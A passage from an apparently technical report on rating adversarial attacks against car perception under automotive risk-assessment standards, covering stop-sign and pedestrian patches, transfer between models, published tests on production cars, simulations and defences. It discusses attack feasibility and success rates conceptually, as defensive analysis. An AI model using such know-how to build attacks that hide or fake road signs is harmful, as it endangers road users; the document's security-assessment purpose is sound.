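Path dominance raises a harder objection to worrying about the pattern at all. An attacker could put a bag over the sign, which needs no expertise and leads to the same collision. Under Breier and Hou's definition, this attack dominates any pattern that takes an expert to develop. The carmaker should therefore deal with missing signs first, for example by comparing the camera's results with a map, and then check whether the pattern still works. The argument does not apply to a patch that hides a pedestrian, because there is no equally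 simple way to hide a pedestrian from the camera.

The five factors also do not capture how long the bag or the pattern would stay in place. Human drivers would notice a covered sign and report it, while a pattern that looks like graffiti could remain for weeks.

### An attacker who never touches the car

Rating the sticker attack as "physical" is questionable. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, the attack-vector approach rates the attacker's distance from the item, which here is the perception system. The attacker touches the sign, which is outside the item, and may be far away when the car arrives.

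None of the four categories fits well. "Physical" describes how the attacker reaches the sign, but not how the attack reaches the car. "Adjacent" fits the short distance between sign and camera, but no network connects them. "Network" fits the attacker's distance from the car, but the attacker still has to visit the junction. For a severe impact, the formula gives a risk of 1 for physical, 4 for adjacent and 5 for network. Because the risk depends so heavily on which imperfect category is chosen, the attack-vector approach is unsuitable for attacks through the road scene.

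### Disagreement about the window of opportunity

Attack potential avoids these categories, but its window of opportunity causes similar confusion. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues wrote *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022) after their first months of applying the standard at a tier 1 supplier, a company that sells directly to carmakers. They call for more realistic and consistent feasibility ratings. Breier and Hou report that Greiner's team found large differences in how analysts understand the window of opportunity, and that the team proposes modified scales.

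Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *WOLVES* that the window of opportunity does not separate remote attacks from physical ones, so they simulate it instead. In their case study, they estimate the probability that an attacker can reach one target vehicle over Bluetooth on two British motorway routes.

A simple calculation shows why traffic matters. If a radio link works within a distance $r$ and two cars pass each other at a relative speed $u$, they stay in range for about

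$$t=\frac{2r}{u}$$

If an attack has a range of 50 metres, an attacker in a car overtaking the target at a relative speed of 5 metres per second stays in range for 20 seconds. An attacker in an oncoming car at a relative speed of 60 metres per second stays in range for less than 2 seconds. An analyst who only asks whether the attack is remote might give both attackers the same label.

For the stop sign, the window could mean the few minutes needed to attach the pattern, the days before someone removes it, or how often a vulnerable car passes. An analyst who has a particular victim in mind might rate the window as difficult and add 10 points. This would raise the expert's sum from 17 to 27 and lower the feasibility from medium to very low. The layman's sum would rise from 0 to 10, which still means high feasibility, so analysts do not need to agree on what the window means when a working pattern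 has been published.

### Whether transfer makes every attacker a follower

The layman's score of 0 is justified only if the published pattern works against the model in the car. Jia and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found that whether a pattern transferred between models depended on the attacker's goal and on how the pattern was made, so their results do not support treating every attacker as a follower.

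Even a low rate of transfer gives a carmaker limited protection, because an attacker can try more than one pattern. Suppose ten published patterns each have a 20% chance of working on a certain car, independently of each other. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx89\%$$

The real chance would probably be lower, since patterns made in similar ways tend to fail on the same models. But an attacker who owns a car of the right type, as in Breier and Hou's owner profile, can print all ten patterns and drive past them. A proficient attacker who finishes in a week would score 3 for expertise and 1 for time, and a total of 4 still means high feasibility.

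Transfer therefore makes a model's secrecy a weak reason for a low rating, although it does not mean that every attacker can simply repeat a published attack. Breier and Hou treat knowledge of the item as public unless evidence shows that an attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from a donor unit. For a perception model, the carmaker would have to show that published patterns fail on its own version, and test again after each retraining.

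### Assurance levels and feasibility targets

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which Breier and Hou still described as "under publication" in their 2026 analysis, is meant to help carmakers tell suppliers how much protection they expect. Its cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) cover how thorough the engineering should be, and its targeted attack feasibility (TAF) covers the result that the protection should achieve.

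In *Overview of PAS 8475*, Lightman (2025) explains that the draft reduces the four cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. A higher level can mean more activities, greater depth, more formality and more independent reviewers. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2026) proposes that CAL1 should need no independent assessment. The assessor would have to come from another team at CAL2, and from outside the department's management and budget at CAL3.

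The level still depends on impact and attack vector, so the poor fit between the vector categories and a road sign still affects it. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, reports that companies may also consider stable features of the design, such as how many barriers separate a unit from outside connections. A unit that communicates directly with other vehicles would count as more exposed than one behind a secure gateway. But a gateway doesn't filter the light that reaches a camera, so a camera behind one is as exposed to a stickered sign as any other camera.

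Krzeszewski lists three targets for targeted attack feasibility (TAF). TAF 1 means medium feasibility after the countermeasures, TAF 2 means low and TAF 3 means very low. In Lightman's example, a carmaker asks for TAF 1 on the communication path of a component behind a gateway. The supplier learns how strong the protection must be without seeing the design of the whole system. TAF appears only in an informative annex, so using it is optional.

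For a perception model, a target means little unless it specifies the attacker. Suppose a carmaker requires TAF 2 for the stop-sign pattern. The supplier could meet it on paper by assuming an expert who needs six months, which gives a sum of 23. But no supplier could meet even TAF 1 against a layman who has a working pattern, because printing takes no effort and the most difficult window adds only 10 points. The supplier has to make the pattern stop working, so a useful requirement would be that no published pattern works and that an expert needs at least a stated time to develop a new one.

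### Evidence that would settle a rating

Under Breier and Hou's table, the stop-sign pattern would need H2 evidence, because the impact is severe and the same pattern could fool every car with the same model. A supplier's statement that it used adversarial training would not count. Until test results exist, the analyst would assume a follower with a working pattern and assign a risk of 5.

Two tests would replace most of the guesswork. In the first, the carmaker prints the published patterns and films them with the production camera, using the same model version that customers have. If any pattern works reliably, the sum is close to 0 and the feasibility is high. If they all fail, the carmaker runs the second test, in which testers who know the model's defences try to develop a new pattern, and records the time, expertise, information and equipment they use. If the testers are experts and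 succeed after three weeks with public information, the sum is 10 and the feasibility is still high. If they give up after three weeks, the carmaker knows only that the attack takes longer than that, which isn't enough to justify the 17 points given to attacks that take up to six months.

Schröder and Breier could not combine such measurements into a single value for effort, so analysts would still have to use judgement when assigning points on the standard's scale. But two analysts with the same test results would have much less to disagree about.

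Outside laboratories could make results from different suppliers comparable. Wooderson points to smart cards and digital tachographs, where independent evaluation is already established, and notes that suppliers could share the cost. The usual objections are that independent evaluation is slow and expensive, is hard to scale to the variety of automotive parts, and can expose trade secrets. Slow testing is a particular problem for perception, because the carmaker might replace a model before the laboratory finishes testing it.

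Nobody yet knows how much these rules would improve agreement. Grimm and colleagues list getting consistent results within and between companies as an open problem. Breier and Hou leave it to future work to test whether separate teams using their method reach the same rating. Giving several teams the same stop sign, model and test results would be an inexpensive way to extend that test to perception.

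## Does fooling the model endanger the vehicle?

A TARA rates damage to road users, but most experiments on perception attacks count a model's errors. An adversarial pattern may hide a stop sign from a detector in 70% of video frames, yet the car may still stop at the line every time. Before using the 70% in a damage scenario, an analyst has to work out what the car does from the time the sign comes into view until the car reaches the junction.

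How the vehicle responds when the model is fooled can change both parts of the risk value, attack feasibility and impact. If the rest of the car stops the attack, the attack path is incomplete and its feasibility falls. If the car brakes for no reason instead of driving through a junction, the attack belongs to a different damage scenario, with its own impact rating.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

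A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph travels 15 metres after it starts to brake if it brakes firmly (6 m/s²) and 26 metres if it brakes gently (3.4 m/s²). An attack that hides the sign only when the car is more than 30 metres away fails because the car still has room to stop, and one that works only in the last 10 metres fails because the car is already braking.

Tracking makes the attacker's task harder because a tracker forgets an object only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) set this number to 5, 6 or 40, using values from driving software and earlier research. If an attack hid the sign in 70% of frames, independently of each other, the probability of hiding it in six given consecutive frames would be $0.7^6\approx12\%$. For 40 frames, it would be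 less than one in a million. In practice, a pattern that works at one distance usually works slightly closer too, so frames are not independent and the true probabilities are higher.

Other parts of the car, and the driver, may also prevent the harm.

| Possible safeguard | How it can help | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Map or planned route | Shows a stop sign or a bend that the camera missed | Does not show pedestrians or temporary signs |
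| Other sensors | Lidar can find a person whom a patch hides from the camera | Lidar and radar cannot read a sign |
| Planning and control | Rules can overrule an implausible steering command | A command to stop may look plausible |
| Driver, at SAE Level 2 | Sees the sign and brakes | May wait to see whether the car brakes first |

A driver can prevent the violation only by reading the signs independently of the car, because waiting to see whether the car slows takes too long. With gentle braking, the car in the example should begin to slow about two seconds before the line. Sato and colleagues put the average driver's reaction time at 2.5 seconds, so a driver who reacts only when the car fails to slow will cross the line before touching the brake.

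### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether the strongest published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from a passing car's viewpoint, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, to measure the detection rate for each stretch of the approach. They then used these rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, a planner and a speed controller processed the detections as they would in a car.

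The attacks had success rates of up to 71% on the models, but in the simulator none of them caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The attacks worked best at distances where the car did not yet need to detect the sign. One attack hid the sign from a YOLO v3 detector in 62% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only about 10% at 15 to 20 metres. At 30 mph, the simulated car could still stop from 15 metres, so it recognised the sign in time.

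Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. The apparent size of a sign is

$$s=\frac{fL}{D}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length, $L$ the real size and $D$ the distance. A car approaching at a steady speed sees a small sign for most of the way, and the number of frames in which the sign has size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight. The new ones followed the real distribution and covered only the distances at which a missed detection could affect braking. On average, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. For one attack on YOLO v5, it went from 0 to 100% at 35 mph, although it reached only 10% at 25 mph.

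The original result of zero violations therefore came from attacks that were not designed for a moving car. It also depended on firm braking. At 35 mph, a car that brakes gently needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, and in that case the old YOLO v5 attack succeeded in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. An existing adversarial T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version did so in about 82%.

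These were still simulations, and the simulated car relied on a single camera to detect the sign or the pedestrian. A map could have provided the stop sign's location, and lidar might have detected the pedestrian.

### Published attacks on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the attacks on four commercially available cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they borrowed or rented. The cars were four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They did not disclose which model they left out or which result belongs to which car.

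The researchers chose three sign-hiding methods that had already transferred between models, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. They developed each pattern on two public detectors, without access to the cars' software, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on a sunny car park roof. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

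| Car and function | Remembers a sign that has disappeared | Successful patterns out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop signs | No | 0 |
| Car 2, stop signs | Yes | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limits | Yes | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limits | Yes | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limits | Yes | 0 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, both against Car 2's stop-sign function, and those two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. One of the three methods had fooled a production car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

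Three runs are too few to rule out any single attack, since one that works 60% of the time would fail all three in about 6% of cases. Together, the 28 failed combinations are much stronger evidence that someone who copies a published hiding attack will usually fail on a car of this generation, though they are weaker evidence about an attacker who owns the right car and keeps adjusting the pattern.

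An analyst would have to rate the feasibility of the attack on Car 2 as high. If an expert needs up to a month to reproduce the pattern, with public knowledge, standard equipment and unlimited opportunity, the standard's attack-potential sum is 10. The impact is less clear, because the researchers observed the display and not the brakes. If the car only shows a stop-sign symbol, the driver loses a reminder but can still see the sign. If the car brakes for stop signs, the attack could lead to a fatal crash.

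### What a car's memory does to an attack

Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign's location until they pass it, whereas an ordinary tracker keeps an object for a few seconds at most. This difference likely explains many of the failures. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present.

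Suppose a car can see a sign from a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs $t$ seconds to register the sign. It then has about $m=d/(vt)$ chances to do so. If an attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ at chance number $j$, its overall success rate is

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

An attacker has to succeed every time to hide a sign, but only once to create a false one. With five independent chances and a 50% success rate at each, the attacker would hide a sign about 3% of the time and create a false one about 97% of the time.

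When the researchers applied this idea to earlier attacks, the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' method against the detector it was designed for fell from 57% to 7%, and that of the strongest hiding attack fell from 87% to 45%. The formula probably exaggerates the difference because it treats the chances as independent. If the attack instead succeeded or failed at all five chances together, both rates in the example would be 50%.

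Hiding attacks are also more likely to succeed at higher speeds, because the car has fewer chances to detect the sign. If a car can see the sign from 50 metres and needs one second to register it, it has about 22 chances at 5 mph but only about 4 at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach in 10% of the slow approaches and 66% of the fast ones. The car-park tests may therefore understate how well hiding attacks would work on a road.

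Memory does not fully explain the results either, because Car 1 resisted all six patterns without it and Car 2 missed the stop sign despite having it.

The prediction about false signs has held up better. In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested their generated images on two production cars, with ten runs for each arrangement. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The researchers moved the car away between runs to clear its memory, so one success could not carry over to the next. They also showed images to 121 people, and only 21% thought the new attack images contained a real sign. A driver would therefore often recognise the mistake, though perhaps only after the car had reacted to it.

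A TARA should treat hidden and false signs as separate threat scenarios, because a vehicle's memory of signs makes hiding one less feasible and creating a false one more feasible. A carmaker that added this memory to defend against hidden stop signs would have to rate the false-sign scenario again.

Both tests checked only what the display showed. Earlier demonstrations did change how a production car moved, and in one of them stickers led a Tesla Model S into the next lane, but each was limited to a single vehicle and particular places.

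Test tracks already have the equipment for a more systematic test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a trial of Tesla's Full Self-Driving at the Mcity track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low platforms that a vehicle can safely drive over. At about 20 mph, the system handled all ten cases of cars turning left and pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The trial covered only ordinary hazards, but repeating the runs with an adversarial pattern on the dummy child's clothes would show whether an attack affects the braking.

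### Simulations in which the car reacts

In a closed-loop simulation, the car's movements change what its sensors record next, so an error can grow or correct itself. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to test patches this way on three complete driving programs from a public competition. They knew the parameters of each program's model but not the program's other code.

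A patch on the road designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane or past a turn all failed, even though they changed the direction the model produced. In two of the programs, a rule compares that direction with the next GPS point on the route and uses the GPS point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched the rule off, the car left its lane in one program, but the steering controller still kept it on course in the other.

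The difference between stopping and steering makes sense, because a route specifies where the car should turn but doesn't rule out a stop. A rule that keeps the car on its route therefore protects against the steering damage scenario but not the stopping one. The results come from two places in one simulated town, and the researchers made the attacks easier by turning off lighting effects on the patches. As far as the researchers know, none of the three programs drives a real car.

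Ma and colleagues' false stop sign also made a simulated car stop needlessly in all 10 runs, while three older versions of the attack never did. The car recognised the older patterns only at short range, when it was too late to react, so range mattered as much here as it had for hidden signs.

Simulations can also start from a perception error instead of an attack. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues inserted errors directly into the information that perception passes to planning in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with such errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and drifting angles all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position brought vehicles closer together but didn't significantly increase collisions. An analyst can use results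 like these to rate the impact of an error, whatever its cause, and then assess separately which attacks could produce it. However, these results come from only one type of junction, which is a narrow basis for an impact rating.

Some cars will also receive perception data from other vehicles. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a 2026 study of this sharing, the attacker falsified position data so that a stopped vehicle appeared to be outside the lane. In 4 of 10 simulated cases, the victim car braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

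Even in a good simulation, the choice of measure can hide the harm. *AD²* (2026), which tests camera attacks on driving programs that also use lidar, adopts the competition's driving score. This score multiplies the completed share of the route by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Running three stop signs therefore multiplies the score by $0.8^3\approx0.51$, almost the same penalty as hitting one pedestrian. A TARA needs a separate count of each offence because the damage is very different.

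Counting collisions is not enough either. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated false radio messages between vehicles. One combination of attacks produced the same total number of collisions as normal traffic, but seven of those collisions involved vehicles acting on false information. The researchers could identify these seven only because they had traced each message to a speed command and then to the vehicle's path. The same tracing would help with perception attacks, because a patch may prevent one crash by slowing traffic and cause another.

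### Defences and the risk that remains

After choosing a security measure, the carmaker rates the attack again to find the residual risk. A rating should change only if tests show that the measure changes the attacker's effort or the harm.

Adversarial training is a defense applied to the model. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's digital tests, attacks succeeded less than half as often against classifiers built to resist them. But the attack feasibility rating should stay the same if even one published attack pattern still works on the car.

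Input checks look for signs of manipulation before the car acts on the data, and their results vary widely. In one of Ghosh's examples, the defences against a patch on a truck were hardly better than guessing. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a check called PoseGuard detected the falsified positions in all 22 closed-loop runs, including those in which the attack failed to change the car's behaviour. Even when a check detects an attack, the car still has to react in time.

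Cross-checks use a second source of information. Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered a stop sign in the CARLA simulator so that the car recognised it late. At 85 km/h, the car stopped about 4 metres before the normal sign but 10 metres past the altered one. When the car also braked for signs that its side camera detected, it stopped 3 metres before the altered sign.

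The researchers also tried a defence without a second camera. The car used the sign's apparent height to estimate its distance, calculated how hard it had to brake, and stopped 7 metres before the sign. This defence does not make the model harder to fool, and it is limited by the car's stopping distance. Even at the researchers' reference maximum deceleration of 9.81 m/s², a car travelling at 85 km/h needs 28 metres to stop, so an attack that hides the sign until the car is closer than that would still succeed. A map is a more independent check than the side camera, which the altered sign may also fool.

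A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's output:

$$f_\theta(x+\delta)=f_\theta(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the proof covers. The carmaker can remove every attack path within that limit from the TARA, including those nobody has invented yet. Attacks with a large sticker or a strong lamp may exceed the limit, and any path that does keeps its rating. The proof also applies only to a particular image $x$. If the model already misreads the sign in that image, the proof guarantees only that changes within the limit won't correct the error.

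The next table applies Ghosh's formula $R=1+I\times F$ to a hidden stop sign. Impact is severe and feasibility is high, so the risk before treatment is 5. The test results in the second column are assumptions.

| Defence | Assumed test result | Rating that changes | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Published patterns fail, and an expert needs up to six months for a new one | Feasibility: low | 3 |
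| Input check | The car detects every attack and stops safely, with moderate disruption | Impact: moderate | 3 |
| Cross-check with a map | The car stops at every sign on the map | Impact: negligible at those signs | 1, but still 5 where the map lacks the sign |
| Certified bound | The proof covers faint changes but not large stickers | None for large stickers | 5 |

Using the map gives the lowest risk value, even though it makes the attack no harder, because the car no longer depends on the camera for that decision. The map does not protect a pedestrian whom a patch hides from the camera. To defend against that attack, the carmaker would need lidar, radar or a much more robust detector.

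### Recorded weaknesses and recorded attacks

The NIS Cooperation Group knew of no attack on a vehicle's onboard AI, but ordinary software flaws are much better documented. Basu, Staron and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 vulnerabilities reported in automotive software from January 2022 to September 2024. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, reports that about 45% of them had a high severity rating, and that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade.

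External applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%, according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026). Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

These figures count weaknesses rather than attacks on cars. One of the largest known exposures left location data and contact details from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars openly accessible online for months, until ethical hackers reported the problem in 2024. The companies seem to have fixed it before attackers took advantage (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*).

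The study is useful for deciding where a carmaker should look for conventional flaws, but not for assessing attacks on perception, because its main source, the US National Vulnerability Database, lists flaws in particular software products. A detector that misreads a sign with stickers on it may contain no programming error to report there. The public lists are incomplete even for conventional flaws. The security vendor VicOne reports in its *2026 automotive cybersecurity report* that 11% of automotive vulnerabilities are outside the public numbering system.

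A carmaker can treat a risk before any criminal exploits it. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after security researchers remotely took control of driving functions in a Jeep Cherokee. The demonstration was enough to prompt a recall because it affected the steering and brakes of a car on sale, which few demonstrations of attacks on perception have done.

### Low threat or poor visibility

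On one reading of this record, the present threat is low. Most published hiding attacks failed on production cars, and a driver can correct many of the mistakes that remain. An attacker can make money by stealing cars or customer data, but little by making strangers' cars run a stop sign. Someone who only wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag instead of fooling the model. On this view, a carmaker with a limited budget should fix its cloud services first.

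Alternatively, the record may be weak evidence because too few cars have been exposed and too few people have looked. In many cars, sign recognition only changes a symbol on the dashboard, so a successful attack would leave no crash to investigate. If a car does act on a false sign, its log may show a confident detection and normal braking. To identify the attack, investigators would have to photograph the sign before someone cleaned it, then test it on the same version of the model.

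The evidence supports the first reading for copied hiding attacks against recent cars with an attentive driver. It does not extend well to false signs, which worked in nearly every run on two production cars, or to driverless vehicles, where nobody can correct the mistake. The record of past harm is least informative for driverless vehicles, because there have been far fewer of them and their behaviour depends most on perception.

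If a carmaker moves a detector from a Level 2 car that only displays stop signs to a Level 4 car, it has to rate the impact again, even if the model and the attack have not changed.
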